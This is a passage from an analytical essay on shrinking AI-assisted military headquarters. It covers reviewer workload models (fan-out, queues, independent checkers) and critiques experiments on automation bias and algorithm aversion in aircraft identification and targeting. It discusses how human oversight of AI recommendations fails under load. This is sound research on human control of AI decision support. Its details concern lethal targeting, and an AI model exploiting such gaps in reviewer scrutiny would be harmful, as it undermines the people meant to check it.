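Another of the paper's warnings is that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. This could apply to a watch officer waiting for a rare alert, but it applies less well to a busy targeting cell, where the difficulty is that too much happens.

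Dividing a headquarters' work into stages helps show which work disappears and which remains. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. In the warehouse example, gathering satellite images is acquisition, labelling the building a depot is analysis, and ranking the available aircraft is part of selection. The strike is the carrying out of the action, which people still do.

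If software only gathers the images, the officer gets them sooner and still forms her own view of the building. If it also interprets them and ranks the options, she instead checks whether its answer is right, which is a different task and not always a shorter one. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Running estimates consist largely of gathering and analysing information, so staff cuts would fall mainly on those tasks. The remaining staff would spend more of their day choosing between options, where mistakes are harder to correct.

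### How many systems one person can supervise

Engineers who work on drones and robots use a measure called fan-out for the number of machines that one person can run at once. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, define it as the time a robot stays usefully active after a command, divided by the time a person needs to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a closely related formula:

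fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can handle, is 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. The operator attends to one drone while the other three fly alone.

This formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. But a drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time. With three minutes of waiting, the formula gives 9 ÷ 6 + 1, or 2.5 drones per operator.

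Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect in a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators had lost situational awareness. The reduction was 36 percent even when the system was highly automated and acted unless the operator objected. Cummings and Mitchell regard the corrected figures as upper limits, not forecasts. They also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time.

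Each machine also takes more of the operator's time as machines are added. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help next, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with ten robots than with three, and so does recalling if the robots are in very different situations.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its user believes it can. The experiment found that the two most common formulas overestimate how many robots a person can handle, and that performance falls further below the upper limit as the gap between these two times grows. This is a problem of calibrated trust, because users check a robot needlessly when they underestimate it and return too late when they overestimate it.

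In a headquarters where a person has to judge every plan, a faster planning program needs attention sooner, whereas greater autonomy usually lets a drone go longer without it. Suppose each plan takes 12 minutes to judge. If a human planner needs four hours to write a plan, the formula gives a fan-out of 240 ÷ 12 + 1, so one commander could keep up with 21 such planners. If a program writes a plan in one minute, the fan-out is 1 ÷ 12 + 1, so the commander could barely keep up with one program.

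The comparison is rough, because leaving a plan unread does not risk a crash as leaving a drone unattended does. The commander can also leave most of the plans unread, but the software's ranking then determines which ones the commander reads.

### Three illustrative calculations

The figures in this part are illustrative and do not describe any real headquarters.

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations a day and twenty reviewers each work one 12-hour shift. Together they have 240 hours, which gives 14.4 minutes for each recommendation. If every recommendation needs two reviewers, each review gets 7.2 minutes. These figures leave no time for meals, handovers or telephone calls. If the reviewers are to stay below the 70 percent mark, the figures fall to about ten minutes and five minutes. Removing ten of the twenty reviewers would halve those times.

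These averages leave out the fact that work arrives unevenly. Suppose that one officer takes 12 minutes on average over a review and can therefore finish five an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, recommendations arrive at random, the length of a review varies widely and each item waits its turn. The average time from arrival to the end of the review, in hours, is then

1 ÷ (reviews the officer can finish per hour − arrivals per hour)

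With four arrivals an hour, the delay is 1 ÷ (5 − 4) hours, or 60 minutes. With 4.5 arrivals, it is 1 ÷ (5 − 4.5) hours, or 120 minutes. One extra recommendation every two hours doubles the delay because an officer who is busy 90 percent of the time has few gaps to catch up. At five arrivals an hour, the backlog grows without limit.

The easiest way to reduce the delay is to review faster. If the officer spends ten minutes on each item instead of 12, the average turnaround time drops from 120 minutes to 40. That is a large improvement if only the queue is measured, but she may have saved the two minutes by no longer opening the photographs.

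Software that speeds up only some sections can create such a queue inside a headquarters. Canter warns that teams which depend on each other may lose coordination if they work at very different speeds. For example, if an intelligence section nominates targets four times as fast, the nominations can pile up because the lawyer still reads at the same speed.

For the third calculation, suppose that 20 of the day's recommendations are wrong and that a checker catches 70 percent of these. One checker misses six. A second checker who works independently also catches 70 percent of those six, so on average only 1.8 get past both. This large gain may justify the shorter reviews. Two independent checkers miss fewer errors than the single checker with twice the time, as long as each of the two still catches more than about 45 percent.

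Independence here means that one checker's miss does not make the other's more likely. Shared data breaks independence because two officers who read the same folder will both miss whatever the software left out of it. Suppose that four of the 20 errors are invisible in the shared folder and that each checker catches 14 of the other 16. One checker still misses six, as before, but adding a second now helps much less because neither can catch four of those six.

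| What the two checkers share | Errors one checker misses | Errors two checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects their mistakes | 6 | 1.8 |
| A folder in which four errors are invisible | 6 | 4.25 |
| A folder in which all six missed errors are invisible | 6 | 6 |

A record of two signatures looks the same in all three cases.

People can also lose their independence when they all start from the same suggestion. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College game from July 2025 in which a planning team asked a language model for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. Players noticed the flaw about thirty minutes later, and even then one of them deferred to the software, saying "The machine said it was okay." Several people on the team could have caught the mistake early, but they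 were all working from the same flawed draft.

In another exercise, strategists in training proposed American responses to a Chinese cyberattack and never considered Taiwan. The model's output also omitted it, because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and two classroom events are too few to establish how often this happens. Still, they show that a language model is a poor check on people's work when it relies on the same papers they do.

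Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, extend the worry to whole armed forces. If many headquarters rely on similar models, they may all miss the same deception. Human staffs also share blind spots, since their officers attend the same schools, but a common platform probably adds a good deal to this risk where it replaces sections that used to keep separate records.

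### The case for a smaller headquarters

The argument for cutting staff rests on freeing officers' time for judgement, not on saving salaries. Much staff work is clerical, such as the tasks Canter lists: creating charts, writing papers, giving briefings and coordinating between offices. Canter is confident that agencies can automate much of it. An officer who no longer copies fuel figures from one slide to another loses nothing of value and may have an extra hour to check whether the figures are right.

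Large staffs also have to coordinate themselves. American University's *AI Is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) describes headquarters that have grown to handle more information, with diminishing returns and "too many cooks in the kitchen". Halving a group from 20 people to 10 reduces the number of possible pairs from 190 to 45. No staff has every pair working together, but each handover between people can cause delay or misunderstanding.

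The most urgent reason for a smaller staff is survival. A big command post needs many vehicles, tents and generators, which an enemy drone can find. An enemy can also trace its radio signals, known as its electronic signature. Extra staff provide little redundancy if one missile can kill them all. Richards and Arrington argue that a smaller and more expert staff could disperse more easily and reduce its signature. In the CSIS report *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations: Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) warn that in a war with China, a staff that cannot spread out and re-form might not survive the opening salvo.

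The survival argument for a smaller staff holds even if the AI is mediocre, because staff who are killed can no longer exercise judgement. But the survival benefit may be smaller than the fall in headcount suggests. Staff spread across five places have to transmit what they could say aloud in one tent. AI agents that depend on a distant data centre also need a link to it, which an enemy can jam or use to locate the command post.

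### What goes missing with the people

The queue model gives an idea of the value of redundancy. When two officers share one queue with eight arrivals an hour, each is as busy as a single officer with four, but the average time from arrival to completion falls from 60 minutes to about 33 because whoever is free takes the next item. If one of the two falls ill, the other can finish only five of the eight items that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by three an hour. A third officer would prevent this, even if that officer looked idle on an average day.

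Richards and Arrington acknowledge that a small staff may not have enough spare people to keep a headquarters working when it loses a network link, or loses a section chief in the middle of a crisis. Peacetime figures will tend to hide this risk, because nobody needs the spare people until something goes wrong.

Cutting staff can also increase fatigue. Filling one post around the clock takes at least two people working 12-hour shifts with no days off. If a section is left with only one expert on a subject, the headquarters has that expertise for at most half the day, unless someone wakes the expert. The expert also spends more of their waking hours on difficult decisions, with fewer routine tasks in between.

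The effect of staff cuts depends on who leaves as well as how many. Some specialists look for markets and clinics near targets. A headquarters may class them as producers of information, but they are also among the few independent checks on the target folder. The Pentagon removed people like these when it cut its civilian-protection staff.

The slowest loss is in skill. Bainbridge worried that the people who monitored automated plants in the early 1980s relied on skills from years of running plants by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. This knowledge grows through use and feedback, and people who learn it only in a classroom tend to forget it. The officers who now judge plans made by software are in a similar position, because most of them learned to judge plans by writing them.

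A young captain who writes a running estimate makes assumptions, hears a colonel criticise them and sees a week later which ones were wrong. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders learn to grasp a confused situation quickly by repeatedly making independent judgements of this sort. If a division cuts a dozen such posts to three, it will have fewer officers with this practice to choose from ten years later, when its small staff needs unusually good ones.

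Armed forces could replace some of the lost practice. Jensen and Strohmeyer hope that small staffs will run war games with AI agents continuously, which might teach officers more than formatting slides does. That is plausible, but officers can learn from simulated mistakes only if the feedback is accurate. Such training also takes people and time. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Part of what a headquarters saves on staff would then go into training.

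### Two ways to cut

Richards and Arrington want to use AI to reduce the headquarters staff who produce information, while keeping most of those who coordinate it and are accountable for it. Most of the cuts would be to staff who synthesize intelligence and keep running estimates up to date. They propose that the Pentagon test this in one designated headquarters.

Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three models for redesigning the staff itself. The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections but gives each an AI agent and a small human team to review its output. In the Relational Staff, groups of agents each write complete plans within seconds, and a few people called switchers, probably including the commander, choose among the plans. In the Adaptive Staff, a small team steers a planning agent while other agents continually revise the plans as conditions change.

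The Networked Staff is closest to what Richards and Arrington want. The Relational Staff concentrates judgement the most, because it has fewer people, who compare whole plans instead of each reviewing one subject. Jensen and Strohmeyer call this "a tremendous amount to ask any staff officer". They expect switchers to be scarce, prone to overload and obvious targets for enemy blackmail or assassination.

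Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff, but the evidence for it is thin. They used three language models, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to assess each design against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile and air offensive, and a landing. Officers then discussed the output in three workshops of about ten people each. The finding that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster is therefore based on language models' predictions about imaginary staffs, and Jensen and Strohmeyer describe the results as "only illustrative". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads Agent Network, supported the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the team used.

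Richards and Arrington have the more careful proposal, but its central distinction, between producing information and coordinating it, is hard to apply. The same officer often does both, and producing the information prepares her to coordinate it. A logistics officer who has spent the morning telephoning fuel depots can tell the commander which figure is doubtful. If software compiles the estimate and she only presents it, she keeps her post but may have little to add to what is on the screen. Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise a version of this problem when they recall the military saying that plans are worthless but planning is priceless.

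Wilcox and Metcalf oppose any major reorganisation for now, partly because language models in their experiments could not calculate, reason about geography or remember reliably. This objection is now much weaker, because the team in the July 2025 game used GPT-4o and models have improved greatly since then. They also argue that planners need to think a problem through before they consult the software if they are to take ownership of it. That argument holds however good the model is. A better model may even make this practice harder to keep up, because officers will find their own thinking useful less often.

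### When the load falls and when it rises

A simple product gives the amount of reviewing that each person has to do:

recommendations × minutes per review ÷ number of reviewers

If software halves the time needed to review each recommendation, but the number of recommendations triples and the headquarters keeps half of its reviewers, each reviewer has three times as much reviewing to do as before. If the numbers of recommendations and reviewers stay the same, each reviewer has half as much.

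Cognitive load falls when software removes a task and the headquarters does not fill the time with more targets. Searching archives, transcribing reports and merging maps are good candidates for removal. Load also falls when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a truck that is obvious once someone has pointed it out. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, says that joining separate systems into one continuous picture should "in principle" make staff work more efficient. The qualification is fair, since officers save effort only if they can trust the picture without rebuilding it.

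The load rises when volume grows faster than reviews shorten, when officers have to reconstruct reasoning that a colleague would once have explained, or when a departing specialist's questions pass to someone who knows less about the subject. A rule meant to protect human control can also increase the load. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) point out in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that requiring an operator to approve every action can overwhelm them. Letting the machine act unless someone objects reduces the number of tasks but encourages automation bias. In one of the drone studies they review, operators performed well when their workload was low, whatever kind of decision support they had, but their performance declined when it was high.

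Cognitive load depends on the mix of cases as well as the hours spent reviewing them, because an hour of doubtful cases is more tiring than an hour that mixes doubtful cases with routine ones. A low load can also be a sign of less scrutiny. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that AI tools can reduce cognitive load in urgent situations, but also that junior leaders will tend to follow recommendations without further scrutiny as their confidence in the tools grows, especially under time pressure. An officer who has stopped checking will feel less strain than one who still checks, so a workload questionnaire could record the change as a success.

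The load is heaviest when the software fails. If jamming cuts off the agents in the middle of a battle, a staff of ten has to do by hand work that once took forty people, and some of the ten may never have done it before.

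## Survey experiments on following machine advice

Workload calculations show when an officer will be short of time, but not how often a hurried officer approves wrong advice. Researchers can measure that by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how many follow the wrong advice. The cheapest method is a survey experiment. Participants work through cases on a screen while a program randomly varies one detail, such as whether the advice comes from an AI or a person. This randomization lets researchers attribute differences in the answers to that detail.

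### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Participants judged by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft, with feedback and no time limit. In the ten scored rounds that followed, the time limit was ten or seven seconds, and some features were partly or completely hidden.

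After giving a first answer, participants read a message with the opinion of a "team member" and could keep their answer or switch. The message described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The wording was otherwise identical. Whether the advice was right was also randomized, so about half of it was wrong. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

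Suppose a participant calls an aircraft friendly and then reads that the AI has called it an enemy. She makes an error of commission if she switches and the aircraft is friendly, and she rejects good advice if she keeps her answer and it is an enemy. But if the AI also calls the aircraft friendly, she has no reason to switch, so researchers cannot tell from her final answer how much she relies on the AI. If the AI is right half the time, it agrees with her in about half of the rounds, however good she is at the task.

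Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got them all wrong. People switched more readily for a human analyst than for an AI when the message described extensive testing, but more readily for the AI when it described an adviser still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may see even an unfinished program as less prone to error than a half-trained analyst.

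### How reliance varied with knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to judge it about right. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate their own understanding. They gave each participant a score that combined a short quiz, exposure to AI in the news or at work, and experience with programming and with products that use AI.

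As predicted, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose with the score and then fell. It was 20 percent at the lowest score, 25 percent at its peak, and 16 percent at the highest score.

A participant who drops a wrong answer because the AI was right has used the advice well, so switching is not always a sign of automation bias. The fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence in an appendix, where they score only the switches that made an answer right or wrong. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of these switches that corrected an answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

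The upper end of the curve is based on few people. The average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The experiment assigned the adviser at random, but not participants' knowledge of AI. People who know a lot about AI may also read a screen more carefully, or care more about solving a puzzle correctly.

A bigger problem in applying the results to headquarters is that most participants could barely do the task. On average, they correctly identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answers, so their willingness to change them reveals little about how trained analysts would behave.

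### Cadets and members of the public

In May 2025, people with military training did the same task. Researchers from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy at West Point compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public (Defense One, 2026). The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 45 percent completed the survey. To match the cadets, the researchers limited the public group to people from the original nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

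The central comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. After adjustment for attitudes to AI, background in AI, practice score, age and sex, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The adjusted error rates are about twice the unadjusted ones mostly because they count different rounds. The unadjusted rates, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, seem to include all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, even those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The adjusted rates, 8.3 and 18.2 percent, include only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. Since the advice was wrong at random about half the time, doubling the unadjusted rates nearly reproduces the adjusted ones.

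| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | 1,592 | 516 |
| Times participants switched to a wrong answer | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rounds with wrong advice, if exactly half | 796 | 258 |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Published rate after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The higher pair of figures is the relevant one for a commander who wants to know how often a reviewer fails to reject a bad recommendation. The 3.9 percent figure would fall further if the AI were right more often, even if the cadets were just as easily misled.

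The 8.3 percent figure may understate how readily cadets followed bad advice, because some had already misidentified the aircraft when the AI gave the same wrong answer. They kept their answer, so the study did not count them. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, they started out right in about 199 of the 258 rounds with wrong advice, and the 20 errors are 10 percent of those. The correction for the public would be larger, since their first answers were probably wrong more often.

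### Was it their training?

The experiment did not test whether training changes how skeptical cadets are of AI, though Defense One's article treats the result as reassuring news that they "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical." The study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, or the same cadets before and after a course, and the researchers say the cause of the difference is beyond the scope of their paper. The "AI" in the task was a short message about an aircraft, which participants couldn't question, but the article introduces the study with people's willingness to accept a chatbot's wrong answers.

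Skill is the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap between cadets and the public. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft, and the public only 52 percent. A cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape can reject the advice without holding any view about AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation. But five untimed aircraft are a crude test of skill, and the adjustment can't remove differences that the test missed.

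The results give little support to the idea that learning about AI explains why the cadets made fewer errors than the public. Cadets scored 0.41 on the background index and the public 0.25, which should place the cadets further along Horowitz and Kahn's curve. But when the researchers compared people with the same score, being in the West Point group still predicted fewer errors, while the score itself had no detectable predictive value. Their model tested for a linear relationship, so it could have missed a curved one. The difference could also come from how West Point selects its students, their training in military tasks, or cadets taking a task about enemy aircraft more seriously.

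The samples also come from different times and places. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. As the researchers point out, recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on the year. But the words "AI algorithm" may have meant different things to people in 2022 and 2025, and the experiment was meant to measure reactions to those words. The researchers also argue that the average person still knows little about AI. The public sample also spans nine countries, and the adjusted comparison does not account for nationality.

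The cadets' adjusted error rate is based on only 20 errors. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent, compared with 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. Because the intervals don't overlap, the two groups probably do differ, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

The cadets' response to information about testing is a better sign of calibrated trust. They switched almost twice as often when the message described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions of testing. These rates are about half the overall switching rates in the study's descriptive tables, and the study does not explain why, so it is safer to use the difference between the descriptions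 than the rates themselves.

The cadets sensibly adjusted their trust to what they were told about testing, but they had no way to discover that the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one in this task. Officers who receive a supplier's test results are in a similar position unless they also see how the software performs on their own targets.

### The reported algorithm aversion

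The West Point study also reports "algorithm aversion", meaning refusal to follow correct AI advice, in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's. It concludes that both groups reject correct advice far more often than they accept incorrect advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to follow correct advice.

The reported algorithm aversion rates of 44 and 45 percent probably don't measure refusal to follow advice. The AI is right in half of the rounds. If the study counts every unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, a cadet who identifies every aircraft correctly at first sight would score 50 percent, even though the AI agreed with her in every round counted as a rejection. A participant who clicked "keep" every time without reading the advice would also score about 50 percent. Both reported rates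 are close to that ceiling.

The number of trials suggests that the scoring worked this way. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the task had an AI adviser, so about 524 easier rounds should have included AI advice. The table lists 516. The researchers write that they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but there should have been only about 262 of those. The public's 1,592 trials are also close to the 1,560 expected for all the easier rounds with an AI adviser.

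A rough correction excludes the rounds in which participants were already right. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and the study recorded a rejection in 229 of them. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, they were already right in about 199 of those rounds. That leaves about 59 rounds in which the AI could have corrected a mistake, and the cadets refused its advice in about 30 of them, or roughly half. The same calculation for the public gives about 304 refusals in 382 rounds, or 80 percent. On these figures, the cadets were better than the public at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

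That conclusion may not hold, because the cadets practised without a time limit and with the whole aircraft in view. If the time limit and hidden features in the test reduced their first answers to guesses, the same calculation gives a refusal rate of 78 percent, almost the same as the public's. Settling the matter would require a recount that separates the rounds by first answer, as Horowitz and Kahn did in the appendix to their earlier study. The West Point researchers concede that participants might keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the system. But participants who keep an answer the system has just confirmed are not rejecting its advice at all.

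Until someone does the recount, the study is moderately good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than young members of the public. It is very weak evidence about algorithm aversion, and it doesn't show that armed forces should worry more about their personnel rejecting advice than about them accepting wrong advice.

### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets are students with an average age of 22, while the people who approve targets and plans are usually much older. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. Lushenko calls the sample elite and relatively small, and is cautious about generalising from it.

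Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of an imaginary product at once to estimate how much each one matters. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. The descriptions varied in nine respects:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- the system's precision
- the degree of human control
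- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of American soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- the kind of regulation
- which other country had adopted the technology.

Each officer rated nine such descriptions from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect on trust. Compared with the lowest number of casualties, the highest reduced trust by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shares control with a human, and international regulation raised it by about the same amount compared with none. Whether China, Russia or an American ally also had the technology made no clear difference. Lushenko cites research on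 senior British officers who weighed largely the same considerations.

The officers' ratings therefore changed with several features that ought to matter, including accuracy, but some of their comments suggest less flexibility. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," before accepting that AI would be a big part of the future.

The survey is less informative about decision support than its title suggests. Its scenario describes a technology in use on the battlefield and the officers don't have to make a decision, although Lushenko presents the survey as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions. The scenario also includes the number of deaths and the contribution to the mission. A commander who receives three candidate plans from a program doesn't know those outcomes yet and has to judge how far to believe the program's forecast of them.

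Lushenko also argues that the results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The trust ratings can't establish this because the officers received no recommendations to defer to. An officer who sincerely reports low trust in AI may still approve its eighth target of the morning because the queue is long and the first seven were fine. Another may report high trust but check every photograph. Trust ratings can help explain what officers want to know before they use a system, but they are a poor guide to what officers will do with its output.

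Surveys can also show that officers approve of technology they don't trust. The full title of *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) adds "that they don't trust" and calls this a serious problem. It may be, but an officer can have good reasons to approve a tool despite doubts, such as having no better one. Such approval does little harm if the doubts lead the officer to check the output, but may do a lot if the officer sets them aside to save time.

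### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Its researchers, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that armed forces use for targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", contrary to widespread fears of automation bias.

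*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) discusses an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky uses the result to criticise legal scholars who assume that humans will approve whatever a machine recommends, but warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

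The criticism is fair, since much of the legal literature treats automation bias as a known fact about targeting. The experiment also has strengths that the aircraft task lacks, because its participants belonged to an armed force with experience of such software and had to weigh an attack against harm to civilians.

A lower approval rate for software's proposals does not by itself show algorithm aversion, since the software's advice may have been no better than the officers' own judgement. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 80 when humans propose them and 70 when software does. The officers trust the software less than their colleagues, but they still approve at least ten unjustified strikes on its advice. Comparing approval rates can show which adviser people prefer, but researchers also need to know which recommendations were right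 to tell whether people rely too much on either one.

The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation, which is an improvement if the recommendations were sound. But detail can also make a mistaken recommendation more convincing, and equal approval rates for humans and software don't show which happened.

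One reader of Schneier's blog asked whether the personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching, since press reports described much quicker acceptance in Gaza. Participants who expect a study about AI and civilian deaths may well take more care than they would on a night shift. Another reader, who had looked through the paper, said that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If so, the outcome depends on the choice of reviewer as well as the design of the screen.

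Sceptical reviewers may also approve many more strikes in total if software proposes many more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Officers who approved AI targets at half the rate of human ones would still approve about 91 times as many. Shereshevsky's figures are illustrative, but they show why an approval rate alone is a poor measure of the consequences of using the software.

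### From ten rounds on a screen to a headquarters

Several features of the experiment make the cadets' 8.3 percent an unreliable estimate for a working headquarters, and most of them suggest that it is too low. At that rate, if software made 1,000 recommendations a day and 20 were wrong, reviewers would accept fewer than two of the wrong ones.

The advice in the aircraft task was wrong half the time. Operational software would have to be far more reliable to stay in use, and that reliability is part of the danger, because an analyst who has confirmed 500 correct vehicle labels in a row has learned that checking rarely finds an error. A ten-round survey with a median length of 12 minutes is too short for participants to form the habit of accepting advice unchecked. They also received no feedback in the scored rounds, so they could not learn from the adviser's record.

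The task also made participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice. In a headquarters, the yellow box usually arrives with the image and the recommendation with the folder, so an officer may never form an independent view. Some researchers regard judging first as a possible safeguard. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, a study in which 150 people judged the guilt of defendants with help from an erroneous AI, predicted less compliance from participants who made their own judgement first. If that is right, the aircraft task includes a protection that most targeting software lacks.

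In the main comparison, cadets could detect the wrong advice by looking at the aircraft. The warehouse officer could catch the flour in the same way, but not the missing market report. The comparison excluded the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, because participants could not verify the advice. That was a reasonable way to isolate automation bias, but it means the low error rates apply to advice that people can check against evidence in front of them.

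The experiment could not measure errors of omission either. Participants received advice only after they had looked at an aircraft and classified it, so they could not overlook one that the software had failed to flag. In a real search, an officer could reject every false alarm and still miss a launcher in an unflagged image that nobody opened.

Higher stakes don't guarantee good decisions, although the Israeli results suggest they might make people more careful. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments with simulated decisions about the use of force. Participants identified a threat, heard a robot's opinion and could then change their minds. The robot's feedback was random, and accuracy fell by about 20 percent in both experiments. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than one that someone was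 an enemy, so they seemed to take the possibility of killing the wrong person seriously. These simulations are somewhat closer to an operator's work than a survey is, but they still test one person at a time.

In a headquarters, officers also work with colleagues and superiors. A second analyst might catch a false label, or might accept it because the first analyst already has. A commander might also order the staff to follow the software unless they can prove it wrong. The West Point researchers point out that such an order could cause the same bad outcomes even if the individual officer had no automation bias and was only following procedure. They suggest studying this through experiments with whole teams.

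## Simulator studies of workload and error detection

Unlike the aircraft survey, simulator studies can measure errors of omission, because they give people a longer task, several things to watch, and an aid that is sometimes wrong and sometimes silent. Researchers can also ask participants how hard the work felt and compare their answers with how many of the aid's mistakes they caught.

### A flight task with an aid that was usually right

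*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The instructions said that the map and gauges were always accurate but that the aid could be wrong.

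The flights contained 100 events, and the table gives the average number each group handled correctly. For the six events on which the aid was silent, any response counted as correct, because it showed that the student had noticed the event.

| What the aid did | Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
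| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Users gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about six, so they did better with it overall. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but on these figures that is true only for events where the aid failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on the events, because 11 extra correct responses to routine alerts would not make up for a strike on a food market.

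Errors of commission were more common than errors of omission. Students followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the map or gauges. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Students with the aid gave similar ratings of difficulty and effort to those without it. They were also no better at following the target with the joystick, as they might have been if the aid had freed some of their attention.

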